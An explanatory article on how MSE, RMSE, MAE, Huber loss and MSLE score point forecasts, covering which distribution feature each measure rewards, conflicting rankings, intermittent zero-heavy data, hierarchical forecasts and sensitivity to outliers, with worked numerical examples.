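# Choosing an error measure for point forecasts: MSE, RMSE, MAE, Huber loss and MSLE

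## Point forecasts and the five error measures

A point forecast is a single number that predicts an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature or next month's sales of a product. It is usually based on a predictive distribution, the probabilities the forecaster gives to all the possible outcomes, which may be written down or only in the forecaster's head. The single number drops most of that information. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) says that forecasts should be probabilistic, then lists reasons people still ask for one number, including decision making, reporting requirements and tradition.

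An error measure is a way to judge forecasts once the outcomes are known, or to compare two forecasters. It gives each forecast a penalty and averages the penalties into one score. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Five common measures are mean squared error (MSE), its square root (RMSE), mean absolute error (MAE), Huber loss and mean squared logarithmic error (MSLE). They can rank two forecasters differently, even on the same few forecasts and outcomes.

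Academic researchers use squared error more than businesses do. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that scored forecasts in this way, 177 used squared error and 51 used absolute error, with some using both. He also collected four surveys of businesses, published from 1982 to 2007. Squared error led absolute error only in the oldest survey (27% of respondents against 19%). In the other three, 6 to 10% used squared error and 20 to 36% used absolute error. The most popular measure in those three was the percentage error, which divides each error by the actual value and so is undefined when the actual value is zero.

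### Errors, and why their plain average will not do

The forecast error is the forecast minus the actual value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, adopts this convention because it fits everyday intuition. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, instead subtract the forecast from the actual value, as many statisticians do. The choice doesn't affect any of the five measures, because each one squares the difference or drops its sign. It does change the sign of the average error, so readers need to know which convention a bias figure uses.

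The average error measures bias, but it is a poor guide to accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 misses by one unit every month, yet its average error is zero. A second forecast follows the alternation but is always half a unit too low, so its average error is −0.5 even though each miss is half the size. The flat forecast therefore looks better on average error, although the second forecast has a lower MAE (0.5 against 1) and MSE (0.25 against 1).

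The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* defines a forecast "error" as the unpredictable part of an observation, not a mistake. This is accurate when the forecaster has used all the available information. Otherwise, part of the error may have been predictable.

### Judging a forecast and training a model

Forecasters use the same formulas to fit models and to evaluate them. To fit a model, they choose a training loss and adjust the model to minimize that loss on past data. They evaluate the model by applying an error measure to its forecasts of data not used in the fitting. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* uses "residuals" for errors on the training data and "forecast errors" for errors on the test data.

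A team can train a model on squared error and evaluate it on MAE, but such a mismatch can bias a comparison between methods because each measure has its own target, the feature of the predictive distribution that gives the lowest expected error (the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error). In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticize papers that compare methods on MAE after training only the proposed method on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error. The proposed method's lower MAE may then be due more to its training loss than to the method itself.

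### The five definitions

The forecast is x, the actual value is y, the error is e = x − y, and the number of forecasts is n. Σ means a sum over all n forecasts.

Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors:

MSE = (1/n) Σ e²

Under MSE, doubling an error quadruples its penalty. Forecasts and actual values can be any numbers, including negative ones, and the score can be zero or any positive number. Its unit is the square of the data's unit, so a forecast in dollars gets a score in "squared dollars", which *Error measures* describes as somewhat unintuitive.

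Root mean squared error cures that by taking the square root at the end:

RMSE = √MSE

RMSE is the square root of MSE, so it accepts the same values and is in the data's own unit. Doubling one error still quadruples its contribution inside the root, but doubling every error only doubles RMSE. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that for unbiased forecasts RMSE estimates the standard deviation of the errors. This does not hold for biased forecasts. For example, a forecaster who is 2 too high every day has an RMSE of 2, although the standard deviation of the errors is zero.

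Mean absolute error drops the sign of each error and averages what is left:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e|

MAE's penalty grows in proportion to the error, so the tenth unit of a miss adds as much to it as the first. MAE can also be computed for any numbers and has the same unit as the data.

Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964, joins the squared and absolute penalties at a threshold, δ. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls the threshold a, but the formula is the same:

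penalty = ½e² when |e| ≤ δ

penalty = δ|e| − ½δ² when |e| > δ

The penalty grows with the square of the error up to the threshold, and by a fixed δ for each further unit beyond it. Subtracting ½δ² from the linear piece makes the two pieces meet, so with δ = 3, an error of exactly 3 has a penalty of 4.5 under either formula. Mean Huber loss is the average of these penalties. Forecasts and actual values may again be any numbers. The threshold must be positive and has the data's unit, so switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit means converting δ as well. The score has squared units, like MSE. Because of the ½, mean Huber loss is exactly half the MSE when no error exceeds the threshold, so comparing its size with an MSE or an MAE means little. It is for comparing forecasters at one fixed δ.

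Mean squared logarithmic error is the MSE of the logarithms, after adding 1 to every value. PerMetrics' *MSLE*, a page from the manual of a software library, writes it out with natural logarithms:

MSLE = (1/n) Σ [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 + y)]²

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the penalty grows with the square of the log of (1 + x)/(1 + y). For small errors on large values, this is close to the square of the percentage error. The added 1 keeps the logarithm defined when a value is zero, but not when a value is −1 or below. The MSLE function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, stops with an error if any forecast or actual value is that low, as the code in CausalML's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._regression* shows. In practice, people reserve the measure for quantities that cannot be negative. The score has no unit, but the added 1 represents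 one unit of the data, so restating sales in thousands changes the result. The square root of MSLE is called RMSLE.

An example in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.mean_squared_log_error* shows the effect of the ratio. The actual values are 3, 5, 2.5 and 7, the forecasts are 2.5, 5, 4 and 8, and the MSLE is about 0.04. Before averaging, the half-unit error on the 3 adds about 0.018, more than the 0.014 added by the one-unit error on the 7.

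(Readers who look up RMSLE in Hewamalage and colleagues should know that their printed formula omits the square. This must be a slip, since without it errors in opposite directions cancel and the number under the root can turn negative.)

### Two forecasters, five scores

Suppose the actual value is 100 on each of five days. Forecaster A predicts 102 every day. Forecaster B predicts 100 on the first four days and 108 on the fifth.

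A's absolute errors add up to 10 and B's to 8, so B has the lower MAE. The squared errors add up to 20 for A and 64 for B, so A has the lower MSE. For Huber loss with δ = 3, each of A's errors is below the threshold and gives a loss of ½ × 2² = 2. B's single error gives a loss of 3 × 8 − 4.5 = 19.5, or 3.9 when averaged over the five days. For MSLE, A's daily log difference is ln(103/101), about 0.0196, and B's on the fifth day is ln(109/101), about 0.0762.

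| Measure | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2 | 1.6 | B |
| MSE | 4 | 12.8 | A |
| RMSE | 2 | 3.58 | A |
| Mean Huber loss (δ = 3) | 2 | 3.9 | A |
| MSLE | 0.00038 | 0.00116 | A |

Four of the five measures favor A, but that count is not a good reason to prefer A, because some of the measures are closely related. MSE and RMSE must rank A and B the same way. On values this close together, MSLE is nearly a rescaled MSE, so B's score is about 3.0 times A's on MSLE and 3.2 times on MSE. The choice between A and B depends on whether one miss of 8 does more harm than five misses of 2. B did better if each unit of error costs the same sum of money, while A did better if small errors pass unnoticed and a large one does real damage.

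The Australian Bureau of Meteorology faced almost exactly this choice when forecasting daily maximum temperature. Taggart reports that forecasters had to supply a single number, with no policy on which feature of their predictive distribution to report or how it would be scored. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the public viewed errors of about 1°C favourably and errors of 4 or 5°C unfavourably, so a team at the bureau preferred five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. MAE gives the preferred record the worse score (1 against 0.8), while MSE (1 against 3.2) and mean Huber loss with a threshold of 3 (0.5 against 1.5) give it the better one. The evidence about the public is thin, but the team sensibly decided which errors were worse before choosing a formula.

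A and B differ in both total error and how that error is spread. An example on a teaching page from The Economics Network keeps the total the same. Two sets of forecasts have no positive errors, and the errors in each set sum to −10, so their MAEs are equal. One set spreads the errors fairly evenly and has an MSE of 2.57, while the other includes an error of −7 and has an MSE of 7.43. RMSE is never smaller than MAE on the same errors, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size, as in A.

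### When MSE and RMSE disagree

On one pooled set of forecasts, MSE and RMSE always rank forecasters in the same order, because the square root of a smaller number is always smaller. The choice between them affects only how the error is presented.

MSE and RMSE can rank models differently when a score is computed for each of several series and the scores are averaged. Suppose model P has an MSE of 1 on an easy product and 100 on a hard one, while model Q has 16 and 64. The average MSE is 50.5 for P and 40 for Q, so Q ranks first. P's RMSEs are 1 and 10, which average 5.5, and Q's are 4 and 8, which average 6, so P ranks first on average RMSE. Taking the root shrinks the gap on the hard product from 36 to 2, but the gap on the easy product only from 15 to 3, so P's advantage on the easy product now outweighs its disadvantage on the hard one.

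Both procedures are called RMSE. *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025) puts the squared errors of every series and time step under a single root. This RMSE always gives the same ranking as the pooled MSE. Here it is 7.11 for P and 6.32 for Q, assuming equally many forecasts for each product. Computing an RMSE for each product and then averaging them gives the opposite ranking.

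The scikit-learn release notes *Version 0.23.2* list a fix for a bug in which the library took the root of the average MSE when it should have averaged several RMSE values. If P and Q are each entered as two outputs of one model, the old code ranks Q first and the corrected code ranks P first. Neither calculation is wrong in itself. Averaging the roots gives less weight to the series with the largest errors, which some users will want and others won't. A published RMSE over many series is therefore hard to interpret unless readers are told whether the root was taken before or after averaging.

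### Three kinds of outlier

Much of the argument over these measures is about outliers, which are values far from the rest. The word refers to three different things, each of which can produce the same error of 8.

One is a recording fault. The forecast was 100, the true value was 100, and somebody typed 92. Another is a real extreme: the forecast was 100 and the quantity, after years of hardly moving, really did fall to 92. The last is a failed forecast, like B's fifth day, when the actual value was an ordinary 100 and the forecast was 108. In that case nothing is odd about the data at all, and the outlier exists only among the errors. MSE, RMSE, MAE and Huber loss depend on nothing but the error, so the penalty is identical in all three cases. (MSLE differs a little, because it also depends on the level of the values.)

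Data Description divides extraordinary cases into "blunders", clerical or measurement errors that an analyst should correct or omit, and "rogues", which are correct but unusual. It suggests that an analyst may do well to leave rogues out of the main analysis too and treat them separately. Leaving rogues out is risky when scoring forecasts, because the extremes may be what users most needed to know about in advance. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of air quality, where predicting the peaks matters most because they are the health hazard.

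A real extreme can be hard to tell from a faulty reading when it is recorded. In the early 1980s, NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica as doubtful, but they turned out to be real measurements of the ozone hole.

*Error measures* advises anyone using MSE to screen the forecasts and actual values for large errors and, if those errors are unimportant, to remove them or switch to an absolute measure. Removing an error is sound when it comes from a recording fault, but removing a failed forecast can hide the failure. Without its fifth day, B would have a perfect score on all five measures.

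## Which forecast each measure rewards

The scores of forecasters A and B depend on known outcomes. Someone who must issue a forecast today has only a predictive distribution, so the best they can do is minimize the expected penalty, which is the average penalty over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Two short derivations show why the mean minimizes expected squared error and the median, the value with half the probability on either side, minimizes expected absolute error.

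### Squared error and the mean

Call the uncertain outcome Y, its mean μ and the forecast x. The trick is to split the error at the mean:

x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − Y)² = (x − μ)² + 2(x − μ)(μ − Y) + (μ − Y)²

Now average over all the outcomes. The first term doesn't contain Y, so it stays as it is. The middle term vanishes, because μ − Y averages to zero. The last term averages to the variance of Y. What remains is

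expected squared error = (x − μ)² + variance of Y

The expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − μ)², where μ is the outcome's mean. The forecaster can't change the variance, and the second term is zero only when x equals μ. The mean is therefore the single best forecast under MSE, however lopsided the distribution is, provided the variance is finite. It is also the best forecast under RMSE.

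### Absolute error and the median

Start with any forecast x and raise it by a tiny amount h. If the outcome turns out to be x or lower, the error grows by h. If the outcome is higher, the error shrinks by h. (Outcomes between x and x + h are an exception, but they stop mattering as h gets smaller.) The expected absolute error therefore changes by about

h × [P(Y ≤ x) − P(Y > x)]

where P stands for probability. As long as more than half of the probability lies above x, this change is negative and it pays to go higher. Once more than half lies below, it pays to come back down. The balance point is the median. If a whole range of numbers splits the probability evenly, they are all equally good.

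The median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it, not on how far away the outcomes are. If the top 1% of possible outcomes moved from 10 to 10,000, the mean would rise by about 100 and the median wouldn't change.

When a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so squared error and absolute error have the same best forecast. The best forecasts differ for the exponential distribution with mean 1, a standard model for waiting times. The probability of waiting longer than x is e^(−x), so most waits are short and a few are very long. Solving e^(−x) = ½ gives a median of ln 2, or about 0.693. A forecast of x has an expected squared error of 1 + (x − 1)² and an expected absolute error of x − 1 + 2e^(−x).

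| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.693 (the median) | 1.094 | 0.693 |
| 0.85 | 1.023 | 0.705 |
| 1 (the mean) | 1.000 | 0.736 |

Every row uses the same, exactly correct distribution, so better data or a better model would not determine which number to forecast. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) makes the same point with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The best forecast for that distribution is about 4.5 under MSE and about 2.5 under MAE. Under Huber loss, the best forecast usually lies between the median and the mean. Under MSLE, it is a mean taken on the logarithmic scale and converted back.

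### Consistent measures and elicitable features

A measure is consistent for a feature of the distribution if reporting that feature always gives the best expected score. It is strictly consistent if nothing else scores as well. Calling a measure consistent is meaningless without naming the feature, since squared error, for example, is consistent for the mean but not for the median.

A feature is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent measure exists for it, which means an evaluator can get an honest report of it from a forecaster who cares only about the score. Some familiar features, such as variance, are not elicitable. Suppose some measure always made the true variance the best report. The best report would then be 0 for an outcome that is certain to be 0, and also for an outcome that is certain to be 2. If a fair coin decides between these two outcomes, the expected penalty of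 any report is the average of its penalties in the two certain cases, so 0 is still the best report, even though the variance is now 1. Gneiting proves that conditional value-at-risk, a popular risk measure in finance that averages the outcomes in the worst tail of a distribution, isn't elicitable either.

Squared error is only one of many measures that are consistent for the mean. Subject to some smoothness conditions, they all have the form of a Bregman function, a result that Gneiting credits to Savage (1971):

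penalty = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

Here φ is any convex function, one whose curve never falls below its tangent lines, and φ′ is its slope. The penalty is the height of the curve at the outcome y above the tangent drawn at the forecast x. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error. No forecast has a lower expected penalty than the mean μ, because the expected penalty of forecasting x minus that of forecasting μ is φ(μ) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(μ − x). This is the height of the curve at μ above the tangent at x, which is never negative.

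The measures consistent for the median have a simpler form, up to a constant factor:

penalty = |g(x) − g(y)|

where g is any function that never decreases (for strict consistency, it must always increase). Choosing g(t) = t gives absolute error, and for positive quantities the logarithm works too. An increasing function keeps the outcomes in the same order, so half of them stay on each side of the median. The mean has no such protection, which is why taking logarithms changes the target of squared error but not that of absolute error.

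Two measures can be consistent for the same feature and still rank forecasters differently. Suppose the actual values are 1 and 10. Forecaster C predicts 2 and 10, and forecaster D predicts 1 and 12. The squared errors add up to 1 for C and 4 for D, so C ranks first. Some economists evaluate volatility forecasts with QLIKE, a Bregman function whose penalty is y/x − ln(y/x) − 1, where y is the actual value and x is the forecast. The QLIKE penalties add up to 0.193 for C and 0.016 for D, so D ranks first. This happens because QLIKE depends on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast, and C's 2 is double the actual value while D's 12 is only a fifth too high.

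*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a way to check whether the ranking of two forecasters can depend on the measure. It shows that every measure consistent for the mean is a weighted mixture of simple penalties, one for each threshold θ. Each penalty is |y − θ| if θ lies between the forecast and the outcome y, and zero otherwise. If θ is the price of an investment and y is what it pays back, the penalty is the money an investor loses or forgoes by acting on the forecast. If one forecaster has a lower average penalty than the other at every θ, that forecaster ranks higher on every measure consistent for the mean. If each has the lower average penalty at some values of θ, the ranking can depend on the measure.

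### A statistician, an optimist and a pessimist

Gneiting used a simulation to show what goes wrong when forecasters aren't told which feature of the distribution to forecast. Each day, the simulation draws Z from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ², and sets the value of a volatile asset to Z². The next day's variance is 0.20 × Z² + 0.75 × σ² + 0.05, so a higher asset value one day raises the variance the next. The asset value averages 1 in the long run.

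Three forecasters predict the value one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and the current σ², which is also the true mean of that day's value, and forecasts exactly that. The optimist says 5 every day, and the pessimist says 0.05 every day. Gneiting then adds a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", who knows as much as the statistician and also knows which measure will decide the contest. These are the scores over 100,000 forecasts:

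| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 |

The statistician easily beats the other two on squared error, but the pessimist, who knows nothing about the day's conditions, comes out just ahead on absolute error. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which is only 0.455 times σ² because the asset value is the square of a normal variable and its distribution has a long upper tail. On a day when σ² is 1, neither forecast is close to the median, but the pessimist's 0.05 is slightly closer (0.405 below) than the statistician's 1 (0.545 above).

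Under squared error, Mr. Bayes forecasts the mean and ties with the statistician. Under absolute error, he forecasts the median, 0.455σ², and scores 0.86, about 10% better than the pessimist. The statistician knew enough to make the same forecast but lost on absolute error by forecasting the mean.

Gneiting also scored the forecasters on relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast. The optimist did best with 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the statistician and 19.24 for the pessimist. Each of the three original forecasters therefore comes first on at least one commonly used measure.

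Gneiting calls these results "counterintuitive and disconcerting", but they don't show that absolute error is a bad measure. A user who lost a fixed sum for each unit of error would have been slightly better off with the pessimist's forecasts than with the statistician's, and much better off if they had told the statistician about those losses in advance.

### Announce the measure or name the feature

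Gneiting proposes two remedies. The evaluator can announce the measure beforehand, so that each forecaster can work out the best number under it. Or the evaluator can ask for a particular feature, such as the mean, and score the forecasts with a measure that is consistent for it. Announcing the measure is enough to run a contest, but naming the feature also lets later readers know what the number means.

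Many requests for forecasts do neither. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out in 2009 that people often ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may then report means, others medians, and others something deliberately high or low. Forecasters at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology were in this position when they forecast daily maximum temperatures.

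An evaluator can also announce several measures that conflict. The US Census Bureau planned to compare its population estimates with the 2010 census using five measures, including RMSE and the mean absolute percentage error. Gneiting calls minimizing these two at once an impossible task, because they reward different forecasts.

A fair die shows how far apart those targets can be. Its mean roll is 3.5, which is the best forecast under RMSE. *Error measures* reports that always forecasting 3.5 gives a mean absolute percentage error of 71% in the long run, while forecasting 3 gives 61% and forecasting 2 gives 52%. Because each error is divided by the actual value, a miss of the same size counts for more when the roll is low, so the measure rewards low forecasts.

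Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* argues that targets matter when comparing models as well as when fitting them. Picking the model with the lowest MAE means picking the one whose forecasts are closest to the median, however it was fitted.

### Can one forecast serve several measures?

In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, Stephan Kolassa explains that no single forecast can be best on every measure unless the measures' targets coincide. An organization that wants both the best MSE and the best MAE should therefore ask for two numbers. Gneiting similarly advises competition organizers who use measures with different targets to let entrants submit a different forecast for each. He does not object to using several measures that are all consistent for the same feature.

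The usual reply is that many users need one number. A sales forecast may go to the warehouse, the finance department and the marketing team, which have different costs of error but would rather share one forecast than work from three. *Forecasting and loss functions*, a paper on an earlier forecasting competition, similarly argues that a single forecast has too many uses for anyone to match the model's training loss to the measure used to evaluate it. Such users may reasonably prefer a forecast that does fairly well on several measures to one that is best on a single measure.

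Kolassa's argument doesn't rule out a compromise between the mean and the median, and how much accuracy it loses depends on the distribution. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, a forecast of 0.85 is only about 2% worse than the best possible on either squared or absolute error. The mean would be 6% worse on absolute error, and the median 9% worse on squared error. If the request is unclear, a forecast between the two is sensible for a moderately skewed distribution like this one.

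### Data that are mostly zero

Rewarding the median, as MAE does, is a bigger problem when most of the values are zero, as with a spare part that sells twice a month or rainfall in a dry place. In *Forecasting Performance Evaluation and Reporting*, Steve Morlidge points out that if at least half of the periods are zero, forecasting zero every time gives the lowest MAE, however large the other values are. This is because the median is zero when at least half of the probability is at zero and none is below it.

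The best forecast under MAE can be zero even when the series isn't extreme. *Error measures* gives the example of three products whose sales follow Poisson distributions, a common model for counts, with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units per period. The third sells twelve times as much as the first, yet the best forecast under MAE is zero for all three. The common scaled errors divide the MAE by a constant to compare different series, but this doesn't change the best forecast.

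Modern Forecasting shows the effect on artificial sales data. Each of 150 values is zero with 60% probability and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10. One method forecasts the average of the first 100 values, and the other forecasts zero. On the last 50 values, the zero forecast has the lower MAE (12.40 against 15.44) and the average has the lower MSE (265.0 against 418.5).

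In a simplified version, sales are 0 with a probability of 60% and 30 otherwise. The best forecasts are 0 under MAE and 12 under MSE. A forecast of 6, halfway between them, is 10% worse than the best on MAE and 17% worse on MSE.

On real data, the same problem can completely hide the differences between models. In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) tested Chronos on daily rainfall records from US gauges. Chronos is a family of AI models that learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further fitting. For each stretch of data, a model was given 512 days and forecast the next 64. The point forecast for each day was the median of 100 simulated values.

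About 73% of the days were dry, so the median forecast was zero on most days. The researchers scored the forecasts with a scaled error, which is the MAE divided by the average day-to-day change over the 512 days. The version of the model with 46 million parameters scored 0.6398, the same as a forecast of zero rain every day.

Larger models made almost no difference to the scaled error. The researchers compared the smallest model, with 20 million parameters, with three larger ones, up to 709 million, and the error was exactly the same on 97.3 to 99.2% of the stretches. But the larger models had better predictive distributions, as measured by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what actually happens. For gauges outside the models' training data, over the same years, cross-entropy fell from 136.9 for the smallest model to 126.3 for the largest. Reducing each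 distribution to its median lost this improvement.

This failure differs from the one in Gneiting's simulation. The forecasts were medians and the measure was consistent for the median, so the two matched, but the comparison was still nearly useless. Consistency ensures that the requested feature gets the best expected score, but not that the feature is informative. As a simple precaution, Yang and colleagues suggest that anyone about to quote a measure "check that it changes when the model does."

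MSE doesn't reward a constant forecast of zero, because it favours the mean, which is above zero whenever sales or rain are possible. That makes MSE a better choice than MAE for data like these, but the user may not need the mean either. A shop that wants to run out of a spare part on no more than one day in twenty needs the 95% quantile, the level that demand stays at or below with a probability of 95%, and neither MSE nor MAE targets that.

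### Why median forecasts don't add up

Forecasters often work on many series at once, which *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) describes as little studied in decision theory. The choice of measure affects whether the forecasts can be added together. The mean of a total is always the sum of the means of its parts, even when the parts are related. Medians generally don't have this property, so a company that adds up its median forecasts for individual products can badly misstate its total sales.

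*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives an example with two products. Each product's sales follow the same skewed distribution (a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 1), with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.678. The two medians add up to 3.356. If the products sell independently, their total sales have a median of 3.672 and a mean of 4.

The sum of the medians is too low because a very large value for one product usually coincides with an ordinary value for the other. The total is therefore less skewed than its parts, and its median lies closer to its mean. The gap depends on how the products are correlated. With a correlation of about 0.78, the median of the total is 3.420, close to the sum of the medians. With a correlation of about −0.66, it is 3.828. The mean of the total is 4 in every case.

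When most of the data are zeros, adding up the median forecasts that MAE rewards can give a useless total. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products independently, and each product's daily sales follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.3 units. The median for every product is zero, so the forecasts add up to zero, while the median of the shop's total daily sales is 300 units.

This matters for companies that need coherent forecasts, where the product forecasts add up to the store forecast and the store forecasts add up to the regional one. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* recommends scoring such forecasts with MSE or RMSE, and with MAE only if the distributions are symmetric, which they aren't for slow-selling products. A planner who wants the lowest MAE at every level has to forecast the total separately and accept that it won't match the sum of the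 parts.

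## What one outlier does to a score, a ranking and a best forecast

People often recommend MAE or Huber loss for data with outliers because these measures are "robust". "Robust" can mean that one outlier has little effect on a forecaster's score, on the gap between two forecasters' scores, or on the forecast that minimizes the measure. A measure can have one of these properties without the others. For example, one outlier can raise a forecaster's MAE without limit, but it can change the gap between two forecasters' MAEs by only a limited amount.

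### The score

Forecaster A from the earlier example predicted 102 on each of five days when the actual value was 100. Suppose somebody mistypes the fifth day's value as 1,000, or as 10,000. A's forecasts are as good as before, but every error score rises sharply.

| A's score | Correct record (100) | Record of 1,000 | Record of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 2 | 181.2 | 1,981.2 |
| Mean Huber loss (δ = 3) | 2 | 539.5 | 5,939.5 |
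| RMSE | 2 | 401.6 | 4,426.5 |
| MSE | 4 | 161,284 | 19,594,084 |
| MSLE | 0.0004 | 1.03 | 4.19 |

All five measures can grow without limit, but at different rates. When the fifth day's record rises from 1,000 to 10,000, A's error on that day grows about 11-fold, as do its MAE, Huber loss and RMSE. Its MSE grows 121-fold, and its MSLE only fourfold because MSLE depends on the square of a logarithm. The record of 1,000 still multiplies A's MSLE by about 2,700, compared with 91 for its MAE.

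If a single error e dwarfs the rest, RMSE is about |e|/√n, so it grows in proportion to that error. RMSE is still far more sensitive than MAE, to which the error adds only |e|/n. In a test of 10,000 forecasts, one error of 10,000 adds 1 to MAE and raises RMSE to at least 100.

A single outlier can raise MAE without limit because MAE is an average. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that users who want to resist outliers summarize the errors with a median or a geometric mean. A's median absolute error is 2 with or without the typing mistake. But these summaries can also hide a real error. Forecaster B was exactly right on four days and 8 too high on the fifth, so B's median absolute error is zero even when the record is correct. B's geometric mean is also zero, because one day with zero error makes the whole product zero.

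An outlier in the history can even improve a model's score. Some measures divide the model's error by the error of a naive benchmark that repeats the last known value. Hewamalage and colleagues show that if that value is an outlier, the benchmark does badly and the model looks better than it is. Scaled errors have a similar weakness. They usually divide by the average size of the changes between values in the training data, and a single faulty value adds two large changes to that average, one when the series jumps to the faulty value and one when it returns.

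### The gap between two forecasters

A ranking depends on the difference between two forecasters' penalties. A faulty record changes both penalties, so much of its effect may cancel. How much cancels depends on the error measure.

Call the forecasts x₁ and x₂ and the recorded value y. For absolute error, the distance from y to x₁ can't be longer than the distance from y to x₂ plus the distance from x₂ to x₁:

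|x₁ − y| ≤ |x₂ − y| + |x₁ − x₂|

The same holds with the forecasts swapped, so the two absolute errors never differ by more than |x₁ − x₂|, whatever the recorded value is. Huber loss changes by at most δ for each unit the forecast moves, so moving the forecast from x₁ to x₂ changes the loss by at most δ|x₁ − x₂|.

Squared error has no such limit. Its gap is

(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ + x₂ − 2y)

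which grows in proportion to y once y is large. The squared-log gap has the same form, with ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + y) in place of x and y. It has no limit either, but it grows only with the logarithm of the record.

On the fifth day A predicted 102 and B predicted 108. This is the gap in their penalties for that day (A minus B, so a negative number favors A):

| Recorded value | Absolute error | Huber loss (δ = 3) | Squared error | Squared log error |
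|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | −6 | −17.5 | −60 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | +6 | +18 | +10,740 | +0.254 |
| 10,000 | +6 | +18 | +118,740 | +0.515 |
| 0 | −6 | −18 | −1,260 | −0.528 |

A has the better five-day score on every measure except MAE when the record is correct, but B has the better score on all five when the record is 1,000. The ranking under Huber loss reverses, as it does under MSE, because the wrong record shifts the difference in scores by 35.5 in B's favor, and A led by only 9.5. Even a bounded gap can therefore reverse a ranking based on five days.

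The bound matters when there are more data. Suppose the same five-day pattern repeats and the data contain one value of 1,000, on a day when B predicted 108. A again scores better than B after 20 days on Huber loss, 335 days on MSLE, and 1,230 days on MSE and RMSE.

One fault can also overturn an MAE ranking if the lead is small. If the value of 1,000 falls on one of the first four days instead, A's error that day is 898 and B's is 900, which turns B's lead of 2 in total absolute error into a deficit of 2.

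These limits give a simple check on a suspicious record. Correcting one record can change the gap in total absolute error by at most 2|x₁ − x₂|, where x₁ and x₂ are the two forecasts for that day. If the observed lead is bigger than that, the MAE ranking stays the same whatever the true value was. For Huber loss the limit is 2δ|x₁ − x₂|. MSE and MSLE have no equivalent check unless the user can say how large the true value might have been.

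A bad forecast can still add any amount to its forecaster's error under MAE or Huber loss, because the limits apply only to a bad record. If B's software fails and predicts 1,000 on a day when the actual value is 100, |x₁ − x₂| is 898, and B loses by that full amount on absolute error. Evaluators usually want this, since the forecaster is responsible for the forecast but not for a typing mistake in the record.

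### Records that are too low

Logarithmic measures are a good way to play down errors at extremely large outliers, as Hewamalage and colleagues note, but a low outlier can distort MSLE more than a high one.

If the fifth day's value is recorded as 0, A's penalty under MSLE is 21.5, compared with 5.2 if it is recorded as 1,000. Squared error reverses the order, giving 10,404 for the 0 and 806,404 for the 1,000. MSLE depends on the ratio between the forecast and the recorded value after adding 1 to each. A's forecast is then 103 times the recorded value of 0, while the recorded value of 1,000 is only 9.7 times the forecast. A high value would have to be recorded as about 10,600 to give A the same MSLE penalty as the 0.

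A recorded value that is far too low favors the lower forecast. On the fifth day that was A's, and A was already ahead on MSLE, so the ranking doesn't change. If the 0 falls on one of the first four days, when B's forecast was lower, B goes ahead on both MSE and MSLE. If the five-day pattern then repeats as before, A needs 50 days to regain the lead on MSE and 235 days on MSLE. A stays ahead on Huber loss throughout, and the MAE gap doesn't change.

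This matters because many databases store a missing value as 0, and sales records show 0 when a product is out of stock, even if customers wanted it. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that unexpectedly low values can dominate the percentage error, and the same warning applies to MSLE. Anyone who chooses MSLE because of a few very high values should check the zeros first.

### The best forecast

Outliers also affect the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster has five past values, 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, treats them as equally likely, and issues the number with the lowest average penalty over them. The table shows how mistyping the 102 affects the forecast.

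| Fifth value | MSE or RMSE (mean) | MAE (median) | Huber loss (δ = 3) | MSLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 (correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.99 |
| 1,000 | 279.6 | 100 | 100.25 | 158.1 |
| 0 | 79.6 | 99 | 98.75 | 39.0 |

The Huber forecast is the value at which the errors, each clipped to at most δ in size, add up to zero, so the value of 1,000 affects it no more than a value of 104 would. The MSLE forecast is a mean on the logarithmic scale, so the high fault affects it less than it affects the ordinary mean, and the low fault affects it more.

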